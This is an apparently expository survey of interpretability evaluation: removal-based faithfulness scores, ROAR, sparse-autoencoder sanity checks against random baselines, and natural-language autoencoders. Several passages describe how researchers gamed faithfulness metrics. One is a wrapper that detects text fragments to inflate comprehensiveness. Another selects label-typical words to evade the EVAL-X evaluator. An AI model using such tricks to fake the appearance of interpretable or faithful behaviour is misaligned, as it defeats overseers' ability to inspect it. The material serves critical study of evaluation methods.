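In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such reversals can occur between any two of three scores: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting output changes from the attribution numbers. They argue that these reversals are not measurement errors. A highlighted word could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is enough to support the prediction, and the highlight doesn't show which. Researchers have to choose the claim that fits the explanation's purpose.

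Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which has to state the principal reasons. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short. To do better next time, they need to know what the refusal depended on, so a score like comprehensiveness seems more suitable than one like sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and find that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

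This seems right, but it settles only what the score should measure. Deleting words may still be a poor way to measure it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model trained on whole reviews may become less confident when it receives "I this movie. The acting is", either because important words are missing or because the text is unlike anything in its training data. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in confidence but can't distinguish between these two causes.

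*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for images. ResNet-50, an image classifier, correctly classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test photographs. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. So about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost reflect missing information that the new networks couldn't do without. The other 63 came from testing the original network on a kind of picture it had never been trained on.

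Their remedy is called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, and the researchers blank out a top-ranked share, such as 10 percent. They train new networks on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method's score. They repeat this for larger shares of pixels, with five new networks each time.

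Three popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually did worse. They also did no better than a filter that marks the edges in a picture without using the model. Only two kinds of method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random choice. Both combine many noisy copies of a basic heat map.

### Is the retrained model still the right one?

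One objection to ROAR is that the new networks are not the one that the heat maps explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but reply that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

Hooker and colleagues' own test on artificial data suggests that the problem is more serious. Each example had 16 inputs, all containing a large shared noise, and four also contained a faint signal that determined the label. The researchers tested a ranking that put the 12 noise-only inputs first, which they called the worst possible. Deleting inputs in this order quickly ruined the model's accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had made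 a bad ranking look good.

But a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the noise-only inputs, because it can subtract their noise from the four inputs that carry the signal. The original model depended on the noise-only inputs, so removing them lowered its accuracy. A model retrained without them can learn to cancel the noise using only the four signal inputs. ROAR therefore measured which inputs a retrained model needs, while a faithful explanation should show which inputs the original model used.

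Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that the ROAR score of heat maps can improve even as the maps lose all their information about the model. For example, suppose images have two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the first pixel determines the label. Half of the heat maps mark the first pixel and half mark the second, depending on which one the model treats as important. After ROAR deletes the marked pixels, a retrained model can be right at most 75 percent of the time. If every heat map marks the first pixel instead, the maps no longer depend on the model, but the ROAR score improves because the retrained model can do no better than guess.

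The same thing happens with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred heat maps with a standard filter, which uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three sets of images. A second kind of blurring improved it in 74. Blurring clearly tended to improve the score, although the comparisons aren't independent and some of the differences were small.

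The likely reason is that blurring a map causes pixels to be deleted in blocks. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy when half of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 28 percent when the deleted half was a single random rectangle. Neither deletion used any information about the model. This may explain part of ROAR's original ranking, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two top-ranked methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

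Another remedy is to train the original model on incomplete inputs, so that the tested model and the explained model are the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that attribution scores predict the effects of input changes within some tolerance and that the model's training covered those kinds of change. Most removal tests fail the second condition. Training this way is the cleanest remedy, but it only helps people who can choose how to train the model. It also doesn't guarantee that the model treats a fragment the same way as a whole text.

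### Better scores for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed how much someone can raise these scores by making a model treat fragments and whole texts differently. They built a wrapper, a program that passes inputs to an existing model and sometimes replaces its output. The wrapper contains a second network, trained to classify each input as a whole text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. For fragments, this network also predicts which label the model gave the whole text.

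When the input is a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's output. When the input is only the highlighted words from a positive review, it returns "positive" with a confidence of 1. When the input is the words left after the highlighted ones are removed, it gives "positive" a confidence of 0. In the film review example, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to its maximum of 0.7, though the reader still sees the same label and highlights.

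The researchers tested this on BERT, an early language model, with the top 10 percent of words as the explanation. They compared three attribution methods and random highlights. Attention uses weights that the network computes for each word, integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word between a blank input and the real one, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. These are the results on Movies, a set of film reviews:

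| Highlights | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Combined score, original | Combined score, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The combined score can't exceed 1, so the wrapped systems came close to the maximum. Comprehensiveness accounted for nearly all of the gain. Without the highlighted words, the original model was still 77.7 percent confident on average, which left plenty of room to lower its confidence. It was already 85.8 percent confident on the highlighted words alone, so sufficiency could not rise much.

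Random highlights on the wrapped model scored 0.77, more than twice the score of the best real method on the original model. The paper gives the same figures for random highlights on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The pattern also appears on a third dataset, MultiRC, where random highlights had a combined score of 0.47 with the wrapper and no method scored above 0.11 without it.

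The wrapper's network sometimes misclassifies a whole text as a fragment. The model's accuracy score didn't change on Movies and BoolQ, but it fell by up to 1.5 points on two other datasets. Hsia and colleagues say that predictions and explanations on ordinary texts typically stayed the same.

The wrapper doesn't make the explanation more faithful to how the model handles the texts people give it, because it runs the original model on those texts and the explanation stays the same. If the wrapped system counts as a new model, the high score could still describe it correctly, since deleting the highlighted words does destroy its confidence. But people want to know how a model handles the texts they actually use.

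In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart, because the wrapper raises the score without making the explanations more faithful. It would also be adversarial Goodhart if someone used the wrapper to win a competition against researchers who wanted faithful explanations. The results on the original model suggest that the score had some value before the manipulation. On Movies, random highlights got the lowest combined score and LIME the highest, so the score at least separated real methods from random highlighting.

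Hsia and colleagues used a deliberate trick, and they did not test whether ordinary training for a high score would have a similar effect. Their result shows that a high score alone does not establish faithfulness when the person reporting it also controls the model.

### Can a separate evaluator prevent this?

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called EVAL-X for a related problem. Some systems use one network to select words and a second to predict the label from those words alone. If the two train together, the first can encode the label in its choice of words. For example, it might select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The second network would then predict well from an explanation that contains no evidence for the label.

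EVAL-X uses an independent network, the evaluator, which learns to predict the true label from texts with random words missing. This training makes fragments normal inputs for the evaluator and gives it no way to learn the code. If the evaluator can't predict the label from the selected words, the explanation was probably a code.

Hsia and colleagues got around this by counting words. After the model predicted a label, they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, compared with the other label. The selection used nothing from the model except the predicted label, so it couldn't show how the model had reached its answer.

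The model's accuracy on Movies was 92.5 percent. The evaluator reached 83.7 percent from ten selected words and 92.4 percent from a hundred. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10 percent as detection, so the evaluator detected explanations of one or five words but not those of ten or more. In a second attack, they trained four copies of the evaluator and selected words that led the copies to the desired label. By their criteria, this attack succeeded with 50 or more words.

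Unlike a comma, the selected words were real evidence for the label. A reader might find them convincing, since "great" suggests a positive review. EVAL-X can therefore test whether highlighted words support a label, but not whether the model used them. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X's designers were less concerned with explaining the model than with justifying the label.

### Searching for the highest score

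If a score measures the quality of explanations, researchers could search directly for the explanation with the highest score. Zhou and Shah (2022) tried this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, keeping the model fixed and changing only the explanation.

They optimized the combined score, which is averaged over every possible number of highlighted words and depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words. The reviews averaged 19 words, which can be ordered in about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways. That is too many to check, so they used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best candidates, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until the ranking is complete. This took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

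They then evaluated the results on four scores that the search had not used. One of the methods they compared with the search was occlusion, which rates each word by how much the model's confidence falls when only that word is removed.

| Score | Better if | Search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score (the target) | Higher | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.469 | 0.006 |
| Label changes when the top word goes | Higher | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
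| Share of words deleted before the label changes | Lower | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
| Correlation of ranking with single-word effects | Higher | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Steadiness of the rise as words return | Higher | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Among the six methods in the full comparison, the search came first on one of the four other scores and third on two. On the last, random rankings beat every method. Zhou and Shah argue that this score is flawed because it rewards a steady rise in confidence as words are added back from the lowest-ranked to the highest. A good ranking puts words that count against the label at the bottom, so confidence should first fall and then rise. Rejecting a score only because one's own method did badly on it would be suspicious, but this score also has the problem that random rankings do best on it.

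Occlusion's perfect score of 1.000 is not an achievement either, because occlusion and this score use the same calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case, a faithfulness test that checks whether the attribution numbers add up to the change in output between two inputs. Methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

Good results on related scores are limited evidence, because these scores all depend on deleting words and could share the same error. Zhou and Shah's stronger evidence comes from models with a known rule. They gave reviews random labels, inserted words that matched the new labels, such as "excellent" or "terrible", and trained a model on the result. The model could succeed only by using the inserted words. The search, LIME and occlusion all ranked these words at the top every time. When the researchers inserted whole sentences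 for one label only, 92 percent of the search's top words were correct, compared with 84 percent of LIME's. When they inserted sentences for both labels, the search fell to 67 percent and LIME to 72 percent.

Optimising the score did not produce absurd explanations in this study, which covers one model and one set of short reviews. This is compatible with the results of Hsia and colleagues, who changed the model but not the explanations. Removal scores are probably safer for comparing several methods on a fixed model than for comparing systems whose developers control both the model and the explanation.

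Zhou and Shah still don't want researchers to rely on these scores alone. They recommend testing whether an explanation makes a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a false pattern that a model has learned.

### Old scores on new models

Researchers still use removal scores for current language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies what happens to explanations when engineers remove some attention layers to make a model smaller. It computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10 to 50 percent of words, as ranked by LIME and a related method. The wrapper of Hsia and colleagues requires only a network that can tell a fragment from a whole text, which a larger model could presumably do at least as well as BERT.

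*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both scores to find which sentences in a prompt influenced a model's generated answer. But models can write plausible text from what they remember of their training data, so an answer may survive the deletion of a sentence that the model would otherwise have used. The paper also treats low comprehensiveness as good, apparently because its version measures how much of the answer survives. A reader who compares its figures with those for film reviews could easily mistake a good score for a bad one, or the reverse.

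Schuff and colleagues argue that a score's validity can "wear off" on a leaderboard, because developers build new systems to raise the score, and the systems on which researchers first checked it no longer represent the ones in use. They found this decline on HotpotQA for a different type of score, but the argument also applies to removal scores.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that explain themselves in words. A model trained on one faithfulness score for these explanations could learn to repeat the entire input as its explanation. This is a prediction, not an experimental result.

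Researchers could repeat the validity check for each new generation of systems, in case a score that worked for older systems no longer does. They could do this by inserting words, as Zhou and Shah did, so that the correct explanation is known in advance. However, this test covers only rules simple enough for researchers to plant, and a score that works for a planted "excellent" may not work for the rules that a large model learns from ordinary text.

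## Do scores for a model's internal features separate learned structure from chance?

Highlighted words show which parts of an input matter to a model, but not what the model does with them. To study that, many researchers break the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), label the features and score the result. They often take a high score as a sign that the SAE has found something the model learned in training. If so, the score should fall when the model or the SAE is random.

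### How a sparse autoencoder works

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, and an activation is the sum of the few patterns that apply at that moment. An SAE is a small network trained to recover these patterns.

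The SAE first encodes an activation x by computing a strength for every feature in its dictionary. It sets most of these strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each remaining feature's direction d by its strength z and adding up the results, along with a constant b:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

In the basic version, training minimises

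loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages the use of many features. Some newer versions drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by using the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

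Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Each activation has 2,304 numbers, and the dictionary has 73,728 features. About 160 features are active at a time in their main comparisons.

The loss doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes an SAE with an unlimited dictionary that has a separate feature for every activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature at a time, but it would explain nothing. A milder problem is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with features for "pig" and "mammal" has to use both for a pig. If its features are "pig" and "mammal except pig", it needs only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty but makes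 the second feature harder to understand.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding most of the directions that make them up. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

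### How a feature gets its score

For an automated interpretability score, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a label for the feature. A judge, also a language model, then uses the label to predict which test texts activate the feature.

SAEBench, the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built, uses 14 test texts per feature. Two have the strongest activations, two more come from a draw that favours strong activations, and ten are random. Suppose a feature is active on phrases such as "due by Friday", and its label is "future deadlines". If the judge identifies three of the four active texts and wrongly picks one of the ten random ones, which we can assume are inactive, the score is

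(3 + 9) / 14 ≈ 0.86.

On SAEBench's test, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 10/14, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 active and 50 inactive texts, so the same judge would score 0.5. A score of 0.86 is therefore more impressive on their test than on SAEBench's.

Other scores start from a concept that researchers choose in advance. In sparse probing, they find the feature most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measure how well it classifies new texts. In causal editing, they change features inside the model and look at the effect. For example, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but keeps French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts alone.

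### Random controls

A random control replaces something learned in training with random numbers and recomputes the score. In a well-known early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps for image classifiers barely changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

Researchers can apply this idea to SAEs by training an ordinary SAE on a random language model, which tests whether a score depends on what the language model learned. They can also keep the trained language model and make part of the SAE random, which tests whether the score depends on the particular features the SAE learned.

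### Good labels for random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights were drawn at random with the same mean and variance, and with versions saved before any training. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that a repeated word gave a different input each time. Scores for this control should be no better than chance.

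For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, write and test the labels. Their main test, fuzzing, marks words in a text and asks Llama whether the marks fit the feature's label. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues also found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The scores therefore separated trained from random models in some cases, but did worse on the larger models.

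The features did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on four words has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it tended to be lower, which means many features responded to only one or a few words.

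This suggests that the trained models had more abstract features, but entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly. It was also high in the noise control, where words had no consistent representation and features responded to many unrelated words. Someone who judged features by entropy alone would rate that noise highly.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with more kinds of score. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, which agrees with Heap and colleagues. Most scores based on known concepts, especially sparse probing, separated the two models much better. The random model did better on one concept-based score, targeted probe perturbation.

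Part of the gap in sparse probing may come from the language model rather than the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on the activations, without an SAE. The classifier was 94 percent accurate with the trained model and 84 percent with the random one. An equally good SAE would probably score lower on the random model, because less information is easy to extract from its activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they designed these scores to compare SAEs on the same language model.

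### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the language model fixed and restricting the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, the directions could move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. These are the results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

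| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The SAE with random directions did well on probing and badly on editing, and the one that stayed near its random start did the reverse.

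"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. Across two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it explained more variance in all 30. Automated interpretability also detected some of the randomness, since only about 30 percent of features with a random encoder scored above 0.7.

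The baseline with the most impressive results was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular target. A feature that starts at r can move towards a target t until it reaches

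0.8r + 0.6t,

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the target. To match the target exactly, a feature would need a starting point with a similarity of at least 0.8 to it, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of this for an arbitrary target. That is correct, but a similarity of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

They also tested tighter limits, which partly answers this objection. When a feature must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a target. With features held this close to their starting points, the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72.

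An SAE that fails completely can also score about 0.5 on editing. One of the SAEs with random directions on Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of 0.500, which is chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The likely reason is that half of the score measures whether an edit leaves other facts alone. An edit that changes nothing does this perfectly and fails completely at the intended change, so it averages 0.5. All the editing scores on Llama and on the later layer of Gemma were between 0.48 and 0.54, so we can't conclude much about the quality of the features from how close those scores are.

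### Why chance can produce good labels

Ordinary text already has structure. A word such as "deadline" is rare, and it enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. A random network scrambles those numbers consistently, so an SAE can still learn a feature that is active on "deadline". The label "the word deadline" is then correct and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of their input, or even add to it. They used small models to show that both are possible, but did not determine which explains their results.

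The language model also writes the label after seeing what activates the feature, so any feature with a recognisable pattern can get a good label. Scores for concepts chosen in advance avoid this problem, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

In the baselines with random or nearly random directions, the encoder still learns. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that these baselines work because the encoder can select a useful combination from a large set of arbitrary directions.

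These results show that a high automated interpretability score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. The labels can still be accurate, since "the word deadline" can correctly describe a feature of a random network. The features of trained models may also be meaningful, because two models can have equally accurate labels even if one set of features is much more interesting. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs". The results don't settle whether SAEs are useful in practice.

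The label score was weak evidence of learned structure from the start. This failure is not an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody had trained the random models or the restricted SAEs to get a good label score.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A score should at least distinguish an accurate label from one that is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how this can fail with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron (a single unit of a network) is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

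| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, so for a neuron that activates on pictures of pets, "animal" scores as high as "pet". Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, so "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores. Intersection over union divides the number of pictures that meet both conditions by the number that meet at least one. Only this measure scores "pet" above the other three labels.

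Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. In the missing-labels test, they randomly delete half of the cases that fit a correct label. In the extra-labels test, they add random cases until twice as many fit. The score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 metrics on vision and language models, and on ideal neurons that match a concept perfectly. Only five metrics gave lower scores for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

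The usual automated interpretability scores are not among the five. Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when half of the test texts activate the feature, as in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy fell for only 54 percent of real neurons. The area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues used, fell for 59 percent.

These scores fail mainly because most features are rarely active. Suppose the "future deadlines" feature is active in one text in 1,000, and someone labels it "expressions of time", which fits that text and 19 others. Only about 2 percent of inactive texts fit the label. On a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts, a perfect judge would expect to make one mistake, for a score of about 0.99. But only one in 20 of all the texts that fit the label activates the feature, so its precision is 0.05. Its recall is 1, and the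 F1 score is

2 × 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.10.

The choice of test texts can matter as much as the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 with ordinary sampling, but 0.66 when half of the sample came from the most strongly activating inputs.

A stricter score would catch more bad labels, but it might not separate trained from random language models any better. If a feature is active only on the word "deadline", the label "the word deadline" is neither too broad nor too narrow, whether the model is trained or random. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric.

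### Auditing the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six SAEBench scores, starting with how much they vary by chance. Five runs on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) with different random seeds gave an average automated interpretability score of 0.839. Chanin calculated that if two SAEs are measured once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

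This affects Korznikov and colleagues' comparison of the baseline's score of 0.87 or 0.88 (their summary and main text differ) with the trained SAE's 0.90. They scored 200 features per SAE, while SAEBench normally scores 1,000. If most of the noise comes from which features are sampled, the threshold for 200 features is √5 times as large, or about 0.036, so the difference could be noise. The trained SAE may still have a small real advantage that the experiment was too imprecise to show.

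Two other scores have more serious problems. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data in which, for example, all professors are men and all nurses are women. They delete the features most tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at distinguishing the professions. For targeted probe perturbation, they delete the features tied to one category and check whether the classifier gets worse at that category more than at the others. Chanin found that at some settings both scores fell as SAEs trained longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse.

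Chanin also used artificial activations made from known features, so that a perfect SAE could be built by hand. At the usual setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. This weakens the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, because that score was one of the two that most clearly favoured the trained Pythia model.

The other score, sparse probing, was more reliable. Its rank correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features used. A version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable score in the audit. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe.

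Even the better scores were unreliable for ranking similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starts, and computed 34 measures. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the top-scoring variant was different for each random start. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily publish an improvement that came from the random start.

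### Starting from concepts that people have marked

Researchers can also start with concepts that people have already marked in the data and look for features that match, instead of writing a label for each feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues do this for models that process images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). For a concept such as "striped belly" in pictures of birds, they use an F1 score to measure how well the pictures that activate a feature match the pictures that people marked. Because an SAE may split one concept among several features, they also search for a small group of features that together match the concept.

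A larger SAE dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same search. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.60 and its untrained version 0.25, while a large one scores 0.65 and its untrained version 0.40. The small SAE has the larger advantage over chance, 0.35 against 0.25, despite its lower raw score.

A match can still be misleading, because the feature might respond to something that often appears alongside striped bellies. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in a single property, such as a solid or a striped belly. Their change score measures whether a feature that matches "striped belly" switches on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. They report that, of the scores they tested, only the matching score and the change score reliably separated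 trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries tended to improve the matching score but worsened the change score.

This is promising, but their control, a fully random untrained SAE, is easier to beat than some of those used by Korznikov and colleagues, in which the SAE's directions are fixed but it can still learn everything else. It would be informative to run the new scores on these partly random SAEs too. The scores also cover only concepts that people have thought to mark, so a feature that matches none of them may be meaningless or may represent something nobody looked for.

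### Dead salmon and statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists reported scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond. The scan covered thousands of small regions, each tested against a lenient threshold, so a few passed by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of regions, the apparent activity disappeared.

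*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. Testing many features also produces false positives. If a random feature has one chance in 1,000 of passing a test, about 74 of 73,728 random features will pass. A simple correction divides the acceptable risk of even one false positive by the number of tests. Keeping that risk below 5 percent would require a threshold of about one in 1.5 million for each feature.

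The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which alternative explanations they want to rule out, test their finding against those alternatives and report how uncertain it is. For example, they could compute a score for a trained model and for 99 random ones. If three of the random models score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a good rank by chance is

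(3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

Training many control SAEs takes a long time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each SAE, so 99 controls would take about 50 days on that processor. The result also depends on which kind of control is used. A trained model might easily score higher than pure noise but not higher than a control in which every feature stands for a single word.

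### When two explanations pass the same test

Statistical tests can rule out chance, but two explanations that contradict each other may both pass them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Explanations of a network are often not identifiable.

A network with two inputs, A and B, might output 1 when exactly one is on. One explanation is that it computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Another is that it computes whether only A is on and whether only B is on, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

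| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations predict the output correctly for every possible input, so more input-output data can't distinguish them. Looking for the intermediate steps inside the network may not distinguish them either. If the network's activations contain A, B and "both", a simple classifier can also find "only A", which is A minus "both", and "at least one", which is A plus B minus "both". The classifier's results would then seem to confirm both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change these values inside the network, one at a time, and see which changes affect the output.

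The SAE with the activation (3, 4) had the same problem. Two features with strengths of 3 and 4 rebuilt the activation exactly, and so did one feature with a strength of 5. The single feature won out because it had a smaller sparsity penalty, which is no evidence that the network used one concept rather than two. Real SAEs can also learn different features each time they are trained. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30 percent of features were the same when they retrained an SAE from a different random start.

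One response is to trust only the features that reappear when training is repeated from different random starts. This would remove many features that arose by chance, but it tests reliability rather than validity. The training method favours replacing "mammal" with "mammal except pig" in every run, so a feature can reappear each time whether or not the language model uses it.

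## What happens when explanations are trained to raise their own score?

Researchers usually write a label for a sparse autoencoder's feature and then score it. In a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), the system that writes the explanations is trained to raise its score, so training favours texts from which the activation can be reconstructed accurately. This makes NLAs a good case for studying how optimisation affects explanations.

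### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and estimates the original activation.

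Plain copies of the model don't work, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation as input in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the summaries. The summaries were educated guesses, because Claude saw only the text and not the activations.

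The main phase of training repeats four steps:

1. The verbaliser writes an explanation z of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ(z).
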